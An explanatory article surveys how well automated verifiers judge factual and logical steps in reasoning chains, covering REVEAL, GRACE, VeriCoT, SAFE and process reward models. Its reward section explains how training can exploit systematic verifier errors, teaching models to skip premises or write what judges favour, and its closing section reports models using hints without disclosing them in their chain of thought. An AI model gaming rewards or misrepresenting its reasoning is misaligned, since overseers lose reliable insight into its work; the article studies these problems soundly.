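Only five verifiers in REVEAL have scores for both two-class attribution and logic, and the weak correlation between those scores depends on one verifier, T5. The correlation is about 0.08 across all five and about 0.67 without T5, although four points are too few to establish a correlation of that size either. Among the prompted models, PaLM-2-L was best at both tasks and Flan-PaLM was second at both, as one would expect if general ability helped with each. There is better evidence for a narrower point, also made by Lee and Hockenmaier, that a classifier trained only on NLI should not be used unmodified to judge inferences. T5, a classifier of this kind, was the best of the six verifiers at checking facts but scored 12 points below the weakest prompted models on logic.

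## Do newer verifiers do better, and what can their verdicts be used for?

Newer verifiers make few mistakes on REVEAL's factual steps. No scores for newer models on REVEAL's logic or whole-chain labels appear to have been published, so evidence about how well they judge inference has to come from other benchmarks.

### Checking facts

Later papers have reused REVEAL's attribution labels. *MiniCheck* (2024) combined them with nine other human-labelled datasets to make LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark in which a verifier decides whether a document supports a claim. Its metric is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected, so guessing scores 50. On the REVEAL part, GPT-4 scored 87.8 and the T5 model that Jacovi and colleagues had tested scored 87.2. On the other nine datasets, GPT-4 averaged 74 and T5 only 58. The REVEAL part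 therefore hardly distinguishes GPT-4 from a clearly weaker fact-checker. It was also the easiest of the ten datasets for 17 of the 18 systems compared.

One reason may be that many REVEAL steps closely repeat the passage that supports them, so a verifier can get them right by matching words. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) drew items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and used a filter to discard statements that nearly copy their source document. The filter removed 26 of the 94 REVEAL items they tried it on, far more than it removed from any other dataset.

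In *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 had the best score on REVEAL's factual steps, a macro-F1 of 93.7. GPT-4.1 scored 93.2, and AlignScore, a specialised model from 2023 with only 355 million parameters, scored 92.2. Bai and colleagues say they used the version of REVEAL that Seo and colleagues had cleaned. It has only 90 items, so each mistake changes the score by about a point and these gaps mean little.

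The same verifiers also scored differently in the two papers:

| Verifier | Macro-F1 in Seo and colleagues | Macro-F1 in Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.6 | 86.9 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 96.7 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.2 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0 | 78.2 |

Different prompts could explain the gaps for the general language models. For these scores, Seo and colleagues gave the models no solved examples, while Bai and colleagues seem to have given them one and asked for a structured analysis of each sentence. Prompts are less likely to explain the gap for MiniCheck, because it is a classifier that takes only a document and a claim. The two papers may therefore not have scored exactly the same items. T5's 88.4 from 2024 is even less comparable, because it comes from REVEAL's full set of factual steps.

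### Errors in the labels

Some of the remaining "mistakes" are faults in the benchmarks. Seo and colleagues had four language models judge 1,749 items from the 14 benchmarks. When at least one model disagreed with the human label, another model assessed whether the dissenting verdict was complete, coherent and well reasoned. This left 344 items, and two of the researchers inspected each one. Of these, 159 were ambiguous (9.1% of all 1,749) and 117 were mislabelled (6.7%). The model was wrong on the other 68.

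Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of the nine verifiers. Three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, overtook MiniCheck, which fell from second place to fifth.

Ten of the 100 REVEAL items in the sample were ambiguous. A verifier that got the other 90 right and guessed on those ten would agree with the original labels about 95% of the time. A score well above 95% on uncleaned items would therefore suggest that the verifier had learned the annotators' habits on debatable cases. The figure for REVEAL as a whole could be higher or lower, because the sample left out unclear statements and near-copies, and Seo and colleagues warn against applying their overall error rate to the full datasets.

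The cleaning also favours language models somewhat. Labels were reviewed only if a model had disagreed with them, so every correction moved a label towards some model's verdict. Errors that all four models shared with the annotators stayed in. With that caveat, the cleaned REVEAL items are nearly solved. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, scored 98.9 after seeing nine solved examples, or one mistake in 90.

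That result covers only the easier version of the task. All these later tests merge contradicted steps with unsupported ones, so they cannot show whether verifiers have become better at distinguishing the two, which was a weakness in 2024. Facts that a verifier must combine from several places are also harder to check. On CoverBench, which contains complex claims about tables and other structured documents, o1 beat MiniCheck by at least 15 points.

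### Checking inference

The closest recent evidence on how well verifiers judge inferences comes from GRACE, a benchmark by Pham and colleagues. Its chains answer questions about a supplied text. Some questions require linking facts across Wikipedia passages, and nearly all the errors in those chains are factual. The others come from logical reasoning exams, where nearly all the errors are bad inferences. The table gives each verifier's F1 for telling sound steps from faulty ones, averaged over the two datasets for each kind of question.

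| Verifier | Fact-linking questions | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 75.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.8 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.9 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.2 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 | 37.3 |

Like REVEAL's verifiers, the small models score much lower on logic. The gap is small among the strongest models and reversed for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests that checking inference was mainly a weakness of less capable models, although part of the small models' gap may come from the data. Faulty steps make up 44% to 49% of the steps on fact-linking questions but only about 30% on logic questions, and a smaller share of faulty steps tends to lower F1.

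None of these scores can be compared directly with PaLM-2-L's 77.6 on REVEAL's logic steps. Pham and colleagues selected difficult test chains for GRACE by choosing ones on which three language models had disagreed. GRACE's logic questions also supply their premises, which many of REVEAL's do not. Step benchmarks in mathematics, such as ProcessBench and Hard2Verify, are even less comparable because their steps can be checked without a source. Pham and colleagues also cite earlier work in which PRMs trained on mathematics did poorly on reasoning in ordinary text.

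GRACE also gives mixed evidence on REVEAL's finding that verifiers did better when they judged each step separately. Gemma 4 31B scored 67.3 when it judged steps separately and 77.5 when it labelled them all in one pass. Qwen3.5 27B did slightly better judging them separately, with 75.6 against 74.6. Both methods produce a verdict for every step, so the comparison is not evidence against REVEAL's advice to avoid a single verdict on the whole chain. Adding a list of common error types to the prompt helped both models, raising Qwen's score by six points and Gemma's by nine.

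Training helped small models more than any prompt did. Qwen3 8B's average score rose from 49.6 to 71.2 after training on about 6,900 chains that language models had labelled. It still scored higher on facts (77.3) than on logic (65.1).

### Splitting the two checks

If a language model judges inference poorly, a developer can use a program that follows formal rules for that part instead. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate each step into first-order logic, a formal language that can express statements such as "every child under 21 qualifies". A solver then tests whether the step follows from what the chain has already established. If it does not, the language model looks for a missing premise in the source text or in common sense, and the solver tries again. A language model also judges whether each added premise is acceptable.

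Their example asks whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The source document says that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify. The method handles the four steps of the chain as follows:

1. *Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.* The language model finds this premise in the question.
2. *Charlie is at most 18 in 2023.* The solver cannot derive this from step 1. The language model adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, and the step then follows.
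3. *A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies.* This follows from the document's rule about children under 21.
4. *Charlie qualifies.* This follows from the earlier steps without a new premise.

If step 2 had put Charlie at 15 or younger, the solver could not have derived that claim. Feng and colleagues call this case a contradiction, but by their own definitions the step would only be unsupported, because a person who is at most 18 may be 15 or younger.

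For REVEAL's black widow chain, this method would probably look for a premise linking spiders to peaches, such as that ripe fruit attracts insects. The logical gap would then become a factual claim that somebody can check. Whether the chain passes would depend on how readily the language model supplies premises, so the old dispute about common knowledge would remain, but it would be easier to see.

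Feng and colleagues tested the method on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law (SARA). The last column below is calculated from their published figures.

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Right answers among passed chains | Right answers among rejected chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45% | 94% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25% | 84% | 80% |
| SARA | 15% | 87% | 79% |

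On the puzzles, which state all their rules, a pass is informative. On the other two datasets, the method rejects most chains, and rejected chains have right answers nearly as often as those that pass. Some rejected chains may well have reached the right answer through a faulty step, but without human step labels nobody can tell how many rejections were justified. The solver's proof also covers only the language model's translation of a step, which may be wrong.

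*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) uses a verifier while the model is still writing. Each step must state one relation between two things, and a separately trained verifier with 8 billion parameters checks it before the next step begins. The verifier checks first for structural faults such as loops, then for things or relations missing from the source passages, and then for wrong relations between things the passages mention. If it finds a fault, it generates an explanation of the problem and the model tries again.

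Across three sets of multi-step questions and five answering models, this raised answer accuracy by 8.8 percentage points on average. When the answering models checked their own steps instead, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%, so the gain seems to depend on a separate, trained verifier. However, Kwon and colleagues use "logical error" mostly to mean a misreading of the source, so their results provide little evidence about inference in REVEAL's sense. Their test set also excluded questions without a fully checkable path to the answer.

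### Using verdicts as rewards

Process supervision relies more on a verifier's accuracy, because the model being trained adapts to the verifier's mistakes. Suppose a developer gives a model one point for each step the verifier accepts, and the verifier has GPT-3's estimated error rates on REVEAL's logic steps, accepting 91% of sound steps and 74% of faulty ones. If the model raises its share of sound steps from 60% to 80%, its average reward per step rises only from 0.84 to 0.88.

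Random mistakes like these mostly make training slower, since sound steps still score higher on average. Systematic mistakes are worse. If the verifier never detects a skipped premise, a step that skips one receives a full point every time, while a sound step averages 0.91, so training would teach the model to skip premises.

When Feng and colleagues showed a model the verifier's objections and asked it to revise its chains, the share of chains that passed rose by 8 to 15 points. Answer accuracy changed by about two points at most, and it fell on ProofWriter. The revised chains may have been better argued, or merely easier for the verifier to accept.

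Many process reward models measure whether a step helps reach the right answer, so even a perfect verifier of correctness would not measure the same thing. Human labellers can mark a step as valid or invalid, but a cheaper method has a model continue from the step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Suppose a chain about whether Texas or California has more people begins by giving Texas 20 million. The figure is false, so the step would fail under REVEAL's criteria, but it would score highly on usefulness because nearly every continuation would correctly choose California. A true remark about the Texas flag would pass a fact check without making the right answer any more likely.

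The two measures also diverge in training. Pham and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with a reward for the final answer alone, and then with an added reward from a PRM trained on GRACE's step labels. Two language models judged what share of the steps in the resulting chains was sound. The table shows the average of their verdicts.

| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer and step reward |
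|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 68% | 64% | 74% |
| Qwen3 4B | 76% | 77% | 77% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78% | 77% | 79% |

The answer reward improved the answers of all three models, but the steps got worse in two of them. The clearest case is the smallest model, whose score on fact-linking questions rose from 17.7 to 39.1 while its share of sound steps fell by four points. Adding the step reward reversed the fall and improved the answers a little further.

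The differences in soundness are small for the two larger models. The judges were also not independent of the reward. One, Qwen3.5 27B, helped label the data used to train the PRM, and the other, Gemma 4 31B, belongs to the same family as a second labeller. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning to write what these models rate highly rather than from reasoning more soundly.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) takes a more favourable view of answer rewards in mathematics, arguing that they encourage correct reasoning as well as correct answers. It judged the reasoning by asking an 8-billion-parameter model whether each whole solution was free of errors. REVEAL's verifiers were most lenient when giving this kind of single verdict on a whole chain. A newer model trained to reason about mathematics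 may be stricter, but the paper's conclusion depends on the accuracy of that model's verdicts.

A formal proof checker would remove much of this doubt about inference. *VeriLogic* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to logical reasoning written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and reports higher average answer accuracy for models from two families. Training may not account for all of the gain, because the system can also repair a failed proof up to three times during testing. Most open-domain questions would first have to be translated into Lean, and that translation could go wrong in the same ways as VeriCoT's.

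### Sound reasoning and faithful reasoning

A chain can pass every check in REVEAL and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. REVEAL checks whether the facts have support and the inferences hold, but not whether the stated reasoning is what led the model to its answer. Pham and colleagues call this second property process faithfulness and note that a step can have it without being supported by the source text, or be supported without having it. For example, if a model's answer depends on the false claim that Jamison Crowder plays baseball, a chain that states this claim is faithful but wrong.

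The opposite case is harder to notice because the chain looks fine. Researchers can look for it by changing the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

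If the hint was right, a chain that left it out could still contain only true facts and valid inferences, and a perfect verifier would have to pass it. That verdict is enough for someone who wants to know whether the answer is justified, but it would mislead someone who used the chain to predict how the model will answer the next question, when the hint is missing or wrong.
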